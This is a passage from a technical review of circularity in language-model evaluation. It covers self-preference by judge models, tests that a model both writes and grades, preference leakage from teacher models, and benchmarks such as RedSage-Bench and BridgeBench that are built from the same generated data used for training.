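Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a more reliable standard, because a program can check some of their criteria. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion is whether the submitted code passes a particular test. They counted how often each judge marked a failed test as passed. Eight of the 12 judges made this mistake clearly more often for their own code than for code from unrelated models. Six of the eight made it about 1.2 to 2.2 times as often, GPT-oss-120B 6 times and GPT-5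 20 times. GPT-5's ratio compares two low error rates, since 97% of its verdicts were correct.

On HealthBench, a test of medical chat responses, the criteria are more subjective and the reference standard, a majority vote of five judge models, is weaker. After adjustment for each judge's general severity, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. Five of the 12 judges underrated themselves, so no single correction would fit all of them.

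A grader's overall leniency or harshness is a different problem from self-preference. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded language models' written work for a Polish legal qualifying exam and gave uniformly higher scores than the official committee. Such leniency makes every system look better than it is, but it does not change their ranking if it is equal for all of them.

### How much of it is uncertainty

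Many experiments on self-preference ask a judge to choose between its own response and another model's, and count the votes for its own when it is the worse one. A judge that got a question wrong may simply be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. To allow for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's own inferior response with an equally inferior one from another model and asked the judge to choose again. Self-preference is then

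P(judge votes for its own inferior response) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior response)

The correction greatly reduced the measured self-preference. On a reading test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers 30.0% of the vote on average, but it gave other models' wrong answers even more, which left a self-preference of −6.5 points. For Gemma 2 9B on general instructions, the figure fell from 43.5% to 22.9 points and remained statistically significant. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance. Most of the judges were fairly small models from 2024 or earlier, so the 89.6% figure may not hold for current models.

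Uncertainty could also explain part of the medical result. A judge that ranked at random would give every answer an average rank of 4.5. If the other judges place a model's answers around seventh, random ranking by that model would look like self-preference. This might account for the small positive figures of the two Qwen models. It cannot account for the result for Claude Opus 5, whose answers the others ranked second on average, because random ranking would have moved those answers down. It also doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers the others already placed near the middle.

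### Recognition or familiarity

Researchers have proposed two main causes for the self-preference that remains. A judge might recognise its own text, or it might favour text that it finds predictable, which its own text usually is. The second cause would also lead it to favour text from closely related models.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied judges from four families of open models, with no judge grading its own responses. A response still got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to that judge per token (a word or part of a word). When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. This is consistent with judges favouring familiar text, but it is a correlation, and some other feature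 of a family's style could explain both the predictability and the extra support.

The evidence for recognition has a similar weakness, because a judge might be more likely to claim a response as its own when it rates the response highly. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each response. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own responses that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. They found less support for familiarity, because the ratio was still 1.48 among the most predictable quarter of responses.

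Self-preference can be measured more cleanly when the models don't write anything. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each pick 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then grade one another's selections. The selections still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made them half the time, against 10% by chance. But self-preference was practically zero (0.003 on a seven-point scale) after the researchers controlled for quality and severity and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. This suggests that much of the self-preference in ordinary grading comes from wording.

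Self-preference returned when the researchers called a selection "your own selection" rather than another model's. The selection's average score rose by about 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true. In the medical study, by contrast, showing the models' names reduced self-preference by 0.09 places. A judge may connect the words "your own" with itself more readily than a product name. Hiding the names is still a poor safeguard, since the average self-preference of +1.22 places came from rankings without them.

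### Three models that wrote and graded their own tests

These studies mostly concern grading alone. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, by Wenda Xu and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, also measures the effect of having the same model write the test and grade the answers. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and the main task was translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with relatively little training text. Each model wrote 200 texts per translation direction, prompted to vary the topic, length and style, and then all three models translated every text.

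To separate the two roles, Xu and colleagues also let each model do only one of them. When a model only wrote the texts, MetricX-QE, an independent neural network for scoring translations, did the grading. When it only graded, the texts came from FLORES-200, a collection of texts by human writers, and the model marked each translation from 1 to 6. They converted all scores to rankings, so that the different scales would not matter, and defined the bias of a model M with peers M₁ and M₂ as

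bias(M) = R(M, M) − [R(M, M₁) + R(M, M₂)] ÷ 2

where R(M, X) is the average rank of M's translations when X writes the test, grades it or does both. Rank 1 is again the best, but here the peers' ranking comes second in the subtraction, so a negative number means that a model favours itself.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
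| Grades translations of human texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes the texts and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All nine figures are negative. Adding the grading role to the writing role made the bias significantly larger for every model. The average ranks behind the bottom row show what this did to the order:

| Translator | Gemini writes and grades | GPT-4.1 writes and grades | Claude writes and grades |
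|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude came last on the other two, and its bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) ÷ 2 = −0.550. A developer who relied on only one of these tests would have picked the model that supplied it.

Xu and colleagues say that the biases from writing the test and grading the answers compound, but their figures support this only when both roles together are compared with test writing alone. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, grading alone produced a larger bias than both roles together. The texts differed, so these results are not strictly comparable, but most of the bias seems to have come from grading and a smaller part from writing the test.

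### Problems with using peers as the yardstick

The formula uses the peers' ranking as the true ranking, although the peers favour themselves too. Suppose three equally good translators each rank themselves first and the other two in random order. Each gives itself rank 1 and gets an average rank of 2.5 from its peers, so the formula gives a bias of −1.5. Its fair rank is 2, so it overrates itself by only one place. The other half place comes from its peers ranking themselves first, which pushes it down.

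Ties also distort the comparison. The ranks in each column of the second table add up to less than 6, so tied translations must share the better place. Claude's test appears to have had the most ties, which lowers every model's rank numbers on that test, including Claude's. Measuring each rank against its column's average changes the combined biases from −0.261, −0.294 and −0.550 to about −0.26, −0.40 and −0.44. All three models still show a bias towards themselves, but Claude's stands out less.

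Neither problem would make a model come first only on its own test, so the basic finding holds. The exact sizes of the effect are less reliable, and measuring how far each model overrates itself would require human rankings of the same translations.

### Where the bias disappeared

The bias was much smaller when the models translated from English into Bemba or Aymara, with combined figures between −0.15 and +0.14. In a second task, the models wrote chat prompts, answered them and graded the answers. Gemini's bias was −0.018 on English prompts and 0.068 on Korean prompts, and Claude's was 0.005 and −0.038. GPT-4.1 was the exception, with a bias of about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba.

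Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to limited proficiency. A model that knows a language poorly relies on a few phrases of its own, which it then handles better than other models do. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara, the repetition was so severe that the text broke down. Gemini was slightly better than the other models at translating its own broken texts into clean English. Choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias that arises when a model writes the test.

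This explanation fits test writing better than grading. When the models graded translations of human texts, their bias was also much stronger for translations into English (−0.30, −0.44 and −0.30) than for translations from English (−0.11, 0.05 and 0.10). People had written those texts, so repetitive model writing cannot have caused the difference. Each model may have a recognisable style when it translates into English. But Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias on the English chat prompts, which the models presumably also answered in English, so neither explanation covers all the results.

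The experiment provides little evidence about bias in ordinary translation between major languages. All three models got nearly full marks for Chinese to English, which left hardly any room for a bias to appear.

The three models also agreed when they ranked much weaker open models. On translation from Bemba, each put Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third, although GPT-4.1 rated Qwen3 somewhat lower than the others did. Xu and colleagues conclude that a frontier model can reliably benchmark open models when the gap in quality is large. That is reassuring for a developer choosing between open models, but the model that wrote the test was not among those ranked. Developers of specialised models often want to know whether their model has caught up with GPT-4, and this result does not help them if GPT-4 wrote and graded the test.

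### From rare languages to technical fields

A general model has seen few documents in a rare language such as Bemba or about a niche technical field such as railway signalling. Its Bemba texts are narrow and repetitive, and its questions about railway signalling might be too. The translation results do not establish this hypothesis, because a model that knows little about railway signalling still writes fluent English, so its questions need not break down or repeat themselves as its Bemba texts do.

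The medical study tests only grading, because physicians wrote all the questions. Self-preference ranged from +0.91 places in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, but the differences between specialties were no larger than chance would produce. The study shows no sign that self-preference grows as the subject narrows. However, even the smaller medical specialties probably have a far larger literature than many engineering standards do.

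The translation experiment also differs from many technical tests in that its judges saw the source text and the translation but no reference translation. In a technical test, the judge often compares responses with a reference answer that the generator wrote. This could add to the bias or, if the reference answer is precise enough, limit the judge's discretion. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), judges checked answers against supplied documents. Among answers that had avoided a planted false claim, judges flagged their own model's answers 4.3 percentage points less often than two other judges flagged the same answers. So bias can remain even when the judge has the evidence, although in this case it was small.

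A proper test of the hypothesis would keep the language fixed and vary the field. Several models from different developers would write questions and reference answers from the same kinds of documents, some in well-covered subjects such as general programming and others in obscure ones. All the models would answer every question, and each would grade all the answers. This would cover every combination of writer and judge, so the effect of writing the questions could be separated from the effect of grading the answers. Experts who did not know which model had written an answer would grade a sample, in place of the peers' rankings. If the hypothesis is right, each model's questions should become more repetitive as the field becomes more obscure, and its advantage on them should grow. If the advantage is the same in every field, or comes entirely from grading, the comparison with rare languages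 fails.

### When the tested system contains the judge

A grading model can distort the result even if it did not write the test. A developer might have a specialised model draft several answers, use GPT-4 to pick the best one, and then report GPT-4's grade for it. This selects answers that match GPT-4's preferences before GPT-4 grades them.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with search systems, using the results of a 2024 competition in which systems retrieved passages for a set of topics. Human assessors and UMBRELA, a judge built on a language model, had graded passages for relevance. The systems were scored with NDCG, which rewards placing the most relevant passages near the top and equals 1 for a perfect order.

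On the original results, UMBRELA was a good substitute for people. Among the top 60 systems, the two sets of grades disagreed about which system was better in about 8% of the 1,770 possible pairs. Researchers usually express this as Kendall's tau, which without ties is

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs in the opposite order)

A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Here it was 0.84.

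Dietz and colleagues then re-sorted each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new lists twice, once with the human grades and once with UMBRELA's.

| | Original systems | Re-sorted by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the opposite order | 8% | 18% |
| Kendall's tau, top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

Among the top 20 re-sorted systems, tau was only 0.44, so the judge was least reliable for the systems researchers would most want to tell apart. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades, which suggests they had almost no room to improve, but the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human grades.

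The human grades also improved after the re-sorting, so part of the gain was real, and adding a judge to a search system can be sensible. But the human grades did not support the near-perfect score or the order of the systems.

The demonstration is an extreme case because the same grades both sorted the passages and scored them, so UMBRELA's score was bound to be high. A real system would more likely use a similar judge with a different prompt, or a different model from the same family, and gain less. In a milder example from the original results, a system with a built-in language-model judge scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's grades and 0.63 with the human ones.

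## When the specialised model was trained on the generator's output

A test can also favour a specialised model because of its training data. Few fields have enough expert-written examples to train a model, so developers ask a strong general model to write training examples, and often use the same model to write the test. Leaving the generator out of the ranking does not help, because the specialised model has learned from the generator and may resemble it.

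### What the specialised model takes over

A shared teacher model passes on facts, mistakes and phrasing. The facts are real knowledge, and teaching them is the purpose of the training. The mistakes can raise the score too. Take the earlier test of 1,000 questions with 100 wrong keys, and a model that matches 15 of those keys before training. If the generator is also its teacher and it matches 35 afterwards, the score rises by

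w × (m_after − m_before) = 0.10 × (0.35 − 0.15) = 0.02

where w is again the share of wrong keys and m the share of them that the model matches. The model has gained two points by learning things that are false. Phrasing matters mainly when a judge model grades free text.

When the training data and the test share source documents, the model mostly learns facts from them, some of which may be outdated. This knowledge is real, but it may not extend beyond those documents. If the training data include every document behind the test but only a small part of the field's other literature, the score overstates how well the model knows the field. AstroMLab avoided this by excluding the review articles behind its astronomy test from its model's training data. Many developers would find that hard to copy, because a cybersecurity model not trained on the main catalogue of attack techniques would be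 a poor one.

A shared prompt template passes on the answer format and the generator's habits in writing options. Shuffling the options hides where the generator tends to put the right answer, but it does not help if the right answer is usually the most detailed one. Suppose a model is unsure about 20% of the questions, and the most detailed of the four options is correct 40% of the time. A model that has practised on thousands of questions from the same template could learn to pick that option, and would gain

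0.20 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.03

over guessing. None of those three points reflects knowledge of the field. Learning to reply with a letter instead of an essay is more defensible, since it lets the model show what it already knew.

If a large Qwen model writes the questions, the mistakes it shares with a small Qwen model favour a specialised model built on the small one over a rival built on Llama. The small Qwen model had the same advantage before it was specialised, so a comparison between the two versions is mostly unaffected. Training the specialised model on the generator's output distorts both comparisons, because the model gains this advantage during specialisation.

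### RedSage

Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues published a cybersecurity model in January 2026 (*RedSage*), along with its training data and a test, RedSage-Bench. They collected 28,637 seed documents, including ATT&CK and other MITRE catalogues, hacking tutorials, Linux manual pages and guides to security tools. The model was pretrained on these documents, meaning that it learned to predict their text. The same documents were the source of 266,180 training conversations and of the test, which has 30,000 multiple-choice questions and 240 free-text ones.

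The paper names the model that wrote the conversations, Llama 3.3 70B, only in an appendix. As the planner, the model read a section of a document and proposed skills to practise. As the augmenter, it turned each proposal into a dialogue. For example, the planner used the guide to arp-scan, a tool that finds the devices on a network, to suggest practice in building commands and interpreting the output. The augmenter then wrote a conversation in which a user asks for a walkthrough.

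A generator wrote several multiple-choice questions per document. A verifier model checked each one against the document, gave it a quality score from 0 to 10, and kept those above 8. The developers inspected samples. Two verifiers had to approve each free-text question before people checked it.

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Writing the training conversations | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Writing and verifying the multiple-choice questions | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B |
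| Verifying the free-text questions | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B |
| Grading the free-text responses | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Starting point for RedSage | Qwen3 8B |

A footnote lists Llama and Qwen2.5 jointly as "Teacher and Verifier", so it is unclear how many of the multiple-choice questions each wrote. RedSage's training data and the test draw on the same documents. Its base model comes from the same family as one of the two models used to produce the questions, and its teacher model was used for at least part of that process. The training conversations are long dialogues, while the main test has four-option questions, so the two do not share a template.

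### Gains on its own test and on other tests

If RedSage scored well on RedSage-Bench mainly because the test resembled its training data, its gain should be larger there than on outside benchmarks. Suryanto and colleagues also report nine scores from six outside benchmarks. The table shows how many points each version gained over the Qwen3 model of the same size and type.

| Version | Gain on RedSage-Bench | Average gain on outside tests |
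|---|---|---|
| 8B, filtered web text only | +0.62 | +1.85 |
| 8B, seed collection only | +0.97 | +3.64 |
| 8B, all pretraining text | +0.81 | +3.75 |
| 8B, after the conversations | +3.88 | +5.59 |
| 8B, after preference training | +2.98 | +5.39 |
| 32B, seed collection and half the conversations | +2.13 | +0.54 |

Every 8B version gained more on the outside tests than on RedSage-Bench. The difference was clearest in the version trained only on the seed collection, which contains the documents behind every RedSage-Bench question. That version gained less than a point on RedSage-Bench and 3.64 points on the outside tests, so training on the source documents evidently did little to inflate its score on the multiple-choice questions.

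The 3.88-point gain after training on the conversations is measured against the ordinary chat version of Qwen3 8B, which scored 2.39 points lower on RedSage-Bench than the base version from which RedSage started. RedSage gained only 1.49 points over that base version. Much of the reported gain therefore comes from RedSage avoiding the drop between Qwen's base and chat versions, which was caused by either Qwen's own chat training or the change of prompt format.

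But points on one test are not directly comparable with points on another. GPT-5 scored 88.68% on RedSage-Bench and 86.29% on the outside tests, while the chat version of Qwen3 8B scored 81.85% and 75.71%. RedSage closed 57% of the gap between these two models on RedSage-Bench and 53% on the outside tests, so its gains are about equal when measured this way.

The outside average also depends heavily on one task, identifying the type of software weakness behind a described vulnerability. RedSage gained 22.7 points on this task, compared with an average of 3.46 on the other eight scores. The answers come from CWE, a MITRE catalogue that is part of the seed collection. RedSage's wider pretraining data also included 194,134 advisories from the US National Vulnerability Database, which usually list the weakness alongside the description, so some of the gain could come from recalling the answers.

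The 32B version shows the opposite pattern, gaining about four times as much on RedSage-Bench as on the outside tests. Circularity would predict this, because the model's specialised training consisted only of the seed collection and half of the conversations, the materials most closely tied to the test. However, the outside average includes a drop of about six points on questions about known vulnerabilities, and without that task the outside gain would be about 1.4 points. The developers also adjusted only about 1% of the model's parameters, so the result is weak evidence about full training. It is still the only comparison in which the advantage on RedSage-Bench is visible.

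These comparisons are better evidence about the shared teacher than about the shared documents. GPT-4 generated SecEval and GPT-3.5 generated CyberMetric, so resemblance to Llama should help less on those tests. But several of the outside tests draw on the same MITRE catalogues as the seed collection, so a gain on them does not show knowledge of other parts of cybersecurity. The best sign of broader knowledge is a 6.65-point gain on SecBench's English questions, which come from open materials and a contest.

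To isolate the teacher model's effect, the developers would need to have another model write conversations from the same documents, train a second RedSage on them, and compare the two versions on RedSage-Bench. If the version trained on Llama's conversations did better on RedSage-Bench but not on other benchmarks, its advantage would come from the resemblance between those conversations and the benchmark's questions.

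### What similarity-based decontamination removes

To guard against contamination, Suryanto and colleagues removed every generated training example whose query had a semantic similarity above 0.9 to a test question. Semantic similarity usually means the closeness of two embeddings, so the filter can catch reworded questions as well as exact copies. It removed roughly 900 examples, a number equal to 2.96% of the size of the test and 0.31% of the training corpus.

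The filter removes near-copies of test questions, but not the facts needed to answer them. One test question asks which command-line option sets the input dictionary for genkeys, a program used in password attacks on wireless networks. A training conversation could open with a general request for help with such an attack and explain the option several turns later. The filter would keep this conversation because the opening query would look quite unlike the test question. The genkeys manual page would also stay, because the filter was applied to the post-training data and not to the pretraining documents.

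It is legitimate for a model to learn an option from its manual page, and filtering out every mention of a tested fact would remove much of the field from its training data. Shared errors are harder to defend. If Llama introduced an error when turning a manual page into a conversation, and made the same error when writing or approving an answer key, RedSage could learn the wrong answer and be marked correct for it. The similarity threshold does not solve this, because two texts can contain the same error in entirely different words.

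Such errors probably explain only a small part of RedSage's gain. The verifier had access to the source document, so it should have caught many wrong keys. If 3% of the keys were still wrong, inherited mistakes could add at most three points, and only if training took the model from matching none of those keys to matching all of them. If the match rate rose from 15% to 35%, as in the earlier example, they would add 0.6 points.

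### Splitting one generated pool

RedSage at least used separate processes for training and testing. In *SDBench*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a framework that can produce both training and test data from the same pool. They used it in bridge engineering to produce a test called BridgeBench and training data for a model called BridgeGPT.

One expert chose four main subject areas and 50 survey papers, and a language model turned these into an outline with 272 detailed headings. A model then wrote question-and-answer pairs from 2,000-token passages of the bridge literature, sorted them under the headings, and rewrote each pair as three to five multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. DeepSeek-V3 did most of this work, and Qwen2.5 models handled private documents. The process produced about 150,000 samples. Guo and colleagues set aside about 8% for BridgeBench and used the rest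 to train BridgeGPT, which they built on Qwen2.5 7B.

Training and test questions therefore share their documents, generators and templates, and one of the generators shares a base family with BridgeGPT. The framework requires the two parts not to overlap, but its published algorithm simply takes 8% of the samples and leaves the rest, with no step to keep questions from the same pair together. If the split were random and each pair had produced four questions, the chance that a test question had at least one sibling in the training data would be

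1 − 0.08³ = 0.9995

A true-or-false question in the training data could then contain the fact that answers a multiple-choice question in the test set, and an exact-match check would not detect this overlap.

On the closed questions, BridgeGPT scored 92.80%, compared with 90.47% for its base model and 91.35% for GPT-4. The 2.33-point gain over the base model is small enough that familiarity with the template could explain all of it. Real knowledge could also explain the gain, and the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

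A harder subset of 100 questions, on topics that an engineering handbook treats as especially complex, offers a partial check. BridgeGPT scored 74.8% on it, against 67.5% for the original model. That is about 22% fewer errors, close to the 24% reduction on the full test. With so few questions, the 7.3-point gap could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3, the main generator, came first on the subset with 83.65%, ahead of GPT-4o at 80.9%. That may reflect its strength or its role in building the pool.

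Experts reviewed a tenth of BridgeBench, but only to judge whether each question was under the right heading. Their agreement of 0.84 supports the outline but does not show that the answer keys are correct. Guo and colleagues report no result on an independent bridge-engineering test. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers to the free-text questions, on which BridgeGPT beat its original model in all four subject areas.

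### Sharing documents without sharing a teacher

Tele-LLMs, a series of telecommunications models with one to eight billion parameters, have a simpler connection to their test, because both were built from the same text. Maatouk, Chirino Ampudia and colleagues (2024), in *Tele-LLMs*, collected about 90,000 research papers, 2,800 standards documents, 19,500 Wikipedia articles and 740,000 web pages. They continued pretraining seven open models on this text and had a language model write 750,000 free-text questions from it for the test, Tele-Eval.

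In this kind of pretraining, the models read the documents rather than a generator's account of them, so they share mainly the facts in those documents with the test. Their average score on Tele-Eval was 25% higher than that of the original models; for example, a score of 40 would become 50.

The gain is probably mostly real knowledge, but nobody can tell from Tele-Eval how far it extends beyond the collection. Maatouk and colleagues argue that the original models had probably already seen most of the public documents, so the specialised models' extra advantage would come from repeated exposure. They also filtered out questions about details specific to one paper, such as its simulation results, so remembering individual papers should help less. The specialised models also did better when tested on predicting and recommending citations, but these tasks, though they have different questions,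 concern the same telecommunications literature.

Tele-Eval records the source document of each question, so a developer could run a better check by withholding a random tenth of the documents from training and comparing the gain on questions from those documents with the gain on the rest. If the gains were equal, the model would have learned something that carried over to unseen material.

### Preference leakage

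Free-text answers allow a more indirect form of circularity. A judge model may favour a student because the student learned to write like the judge during training, even if the judge wrote neither the response nor the question. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. It differs from self-preference because the judge is grading another model's answers.

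They gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of responses. The small models were Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, in versions that had not yet had any chat training, so that no other teacher's style would interfere. The three large models then judged head-to-head comparisons between the students. For two large models A and B, the preference leakage score simplifies to

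½ × [(W(A, A) − W(A, B)) ÷ (W(A, A) + W(A, B)) + (W(B, B) − W(B, A)) ÷ (W(B, B) + W(B, A))]

where W(A, B) is the share of comparisons that A's student wins with B as the judge. If each student wins 62% of the time before its own teacher and 38% before the other, the score is 24%. A score of zero means that the two judges give each student the same win rate on average.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
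|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large for two of the three pairs and almost absent for the third. Because the score compares two judges, a score of zero can mean that neither has a bias or that both have the same one. All the large scores involve Gemini, so GPT-4o and Llama may favour similar answers. Choosing a judge from a different company would then give less protection against bias than it seems to.

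The score also depends on how closely the judge is related to the teacher. For Mistral students taught by GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% when each teacher was also a judge, 8.9% when the judges were closely related models (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 2.8% when they were older, more distantly related models. Training on a teacher's full responses raised the score much more than training on its choices between two responses, which gave 5.2%. When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's responses with other data, the score rose with the teacher's share, and there was no safe threshold.

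Style seems to be an important cause. Another model rewrote the students' responses to remove one feature at a time while keeping the meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing format reduced it to 9.8%, and removing wording reduced it to 11.2%. The judges did little better than guessing when asked to identify their students, so they did not need to recognise them to favour them. A small classifier trained for the purpose, however, could tell the three students' responses apart 82.4% of the time.

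None of this proves that the judges were wrong, since a teacher's style might also be better. A separate analysis gives more direct evidence by checking GPT-4's judgments against human preferences, in comparisons between a model trained on GPT-4's outputs and another model. GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other model. A calibration method that used a separate set of examples lowered the gap to 7.3 points.

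RedSage meets the main conditions for preference leakage on its 240 free-text questions, because Llama 3.3 70B both wrote its training conversations and graded its responses. The final version of RedSage gave correct answers 7 percentage points more often than the runner-up, Qwen3 8B, a difference of about 17 questions. But immediately after training on those conversations, when Llama's influence should have been strongest, RedSage was correct about as often as Qwen and had a lower quality score. The lead appeared only after further training on general preference data, so leakage from Llama is not an obvious explanation for it.

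Preference leakage cannot affect the multiple-choice results, because no judge model graded them. Among free-text questions, Li and colleagues found the least leakage on those with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and more on programming and writing. A technical test that asks for a specific command or value should therefore show less leakage than one that asks for an explanation.

### Shared mistakes without a shared teacher

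Two models can also make the same mistakes without either having learned from the other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this with a score that compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not only its final choice.

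Nine judge models then decided, without an answer key, whether free-text answers to 8,707 questions were correct. Every judge gave higher scores to models with a higher κ, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. Goel and colleagues note that these correlations do not prove that similarity caused the higher scores. A reference answer would also leave less room for a judge's own errors to affect its scores.

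Kim and colleagues also measured how much more models' errors overlap when the models share a company or base architecture. In the larger of their two sets of test results, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. These figures roughly indicate how much a shared base family could add to the overlap when Qwen2.5 writes or verifies questions for a model built on Qwen3.

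Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same among 130 models after excluding comparisons within a company. So if a specialised model matches more of the generator's wrong answer keys after training, it may have learned those errors from the generator, or it may just have become more accurate and so share more mistakes with strong models in general. Telling these apart would require an equally accurate model trained on a different model's output.

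Shared mistakes also weaken checks that rely on agreement between models, such as RedSage's requirement that two verifiers approve each free-text question. Suppose each verifier wrongly passes 10% of the faulty items. If their mistakes were independent, only 1% would get past both. If the second verifier also passed 60% of the faulty items that the first one passed, 6% would get past both. Larger groups have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

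Developers cannot always find out which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, but knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A developer who used one of these models to write a test for a system built on the other could reasonably have considered the test independent.

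## Whether generated questions are easier and rank models differently

A question generator can distort a test even if it has no connection to the systems tested. Its questions may be easier than those a person would write, or may reward different abilities, and either could change which model ranks first, even when the answer key is correct.

### Validity, difficulty and discrimination

An item is valid if it meets its specification. Usually this means that it tests the intended knowledge or skill, makes sense and has a correct key. Its difficulty is the share of models that get it wrong. Its discrimination is how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones, and a simple measure is

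D = p_strong − p_weak

where the two terms are the shares of the stronger half and the weaker half of the models that answer correctly. Some invented telecommunications items show how the three properties can come apart:

| Item | Stronger half | Weaker half | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the abbreviation LTE stands for | 100% | 98% | 0.02 |
| A default timer value printed in one annex | 26% | 24% | 0.02 |
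| Which of four faults explains a dropped call | 80% | 45% | 0.35 |
| The dropped-call question with a wrong key | 10% | 25% | −0.15 |

The questions about LTE and the timer are both valid, but they are almost no help to a developer choosing between models, because every model correctly answers what LTE stands for and can get the timer value right only by chance. Including such items in a pooled score only narrows the gaps between models.

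Difficulty puts a limit on discrimination. If the two halves are equal in size and p is the share of all models that answer correctly, then

D ≤ 2 × min(p, 1 − p)

For the LTE question, p is 0.99, so D cannot exceed 0.02. A question of medium difficulty can have a high D, but it doesn't always, because models may get it right or wrong for reasons unrelated to their ability.

Reviewers can judge an item's validity by reading it, but measuring its difficulty and discrimination requires running models on it. In *YourBench*, Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues (2025) had 26 models write questions from recent documents, and trained annotators rated about 2,000 of them. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the highest share of valid questions, 96%, but its questions were also the least varied and often routine. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the most varied questions, of which 81% were valid. DeepSeek-V3 did well on both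 validity and variety, so developers do not always have to choose between them.

### GPT-4 Turbo's versions of two human tests

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares human and generated questions written to the same specification, using two reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. CondaQA's questions are about the implications of a negation, for example whether a composer's estate would still earn royalties if he had copyrighted a song. DROP's questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic with facts from the passage. Both tests also include edited passages or questions, which show whether a model detects a small change in meaning.

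The instructions for human annotators made poor prompts, so Gill and colleagues developed new ones over several rounds. In the final procedure, GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions for each passage, and further model calls filtered out unsuitable ones, such as those that needed outside knowledge. One of the researchers checked samples of 100 or slightly more generated questions and judged 72.8% valid for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP.

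Sixteen researchers and doctoral students in language processing then compared generated items with human ones and chose whichever better met the specification. They often preferred the generated edits, but by small margins. Generated edits that changed what a negation covered won 12 comparisons and lost 11, and paraphrases won 10 and lost 6. Those that added a reasoning step to a DROP question won 6 and lost 11. The margins in favour of generated items are much wider among cases where the reviewer and the researcher both considered the generated item valid, but that selection excludes poor generated items but not poor human ones. The reviewers also judged only 58.1% of the human CondaQA questions valid, against 64.5% of the generated ones, so human authors don't always meet the specification either.

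To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept the generated items that one of them considered valid. Three people answered each question, and it stayed in if at least two agreed. Five models then took both versions of each test. The CondaQA figures are percent accuracy, and the DROP figures measure word overlap between the response and the correct answer, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
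|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (generator) | 76.7 (2nd) | 79.7 (4th) | 59.3 (3rd) | 81.8 (3rd) |
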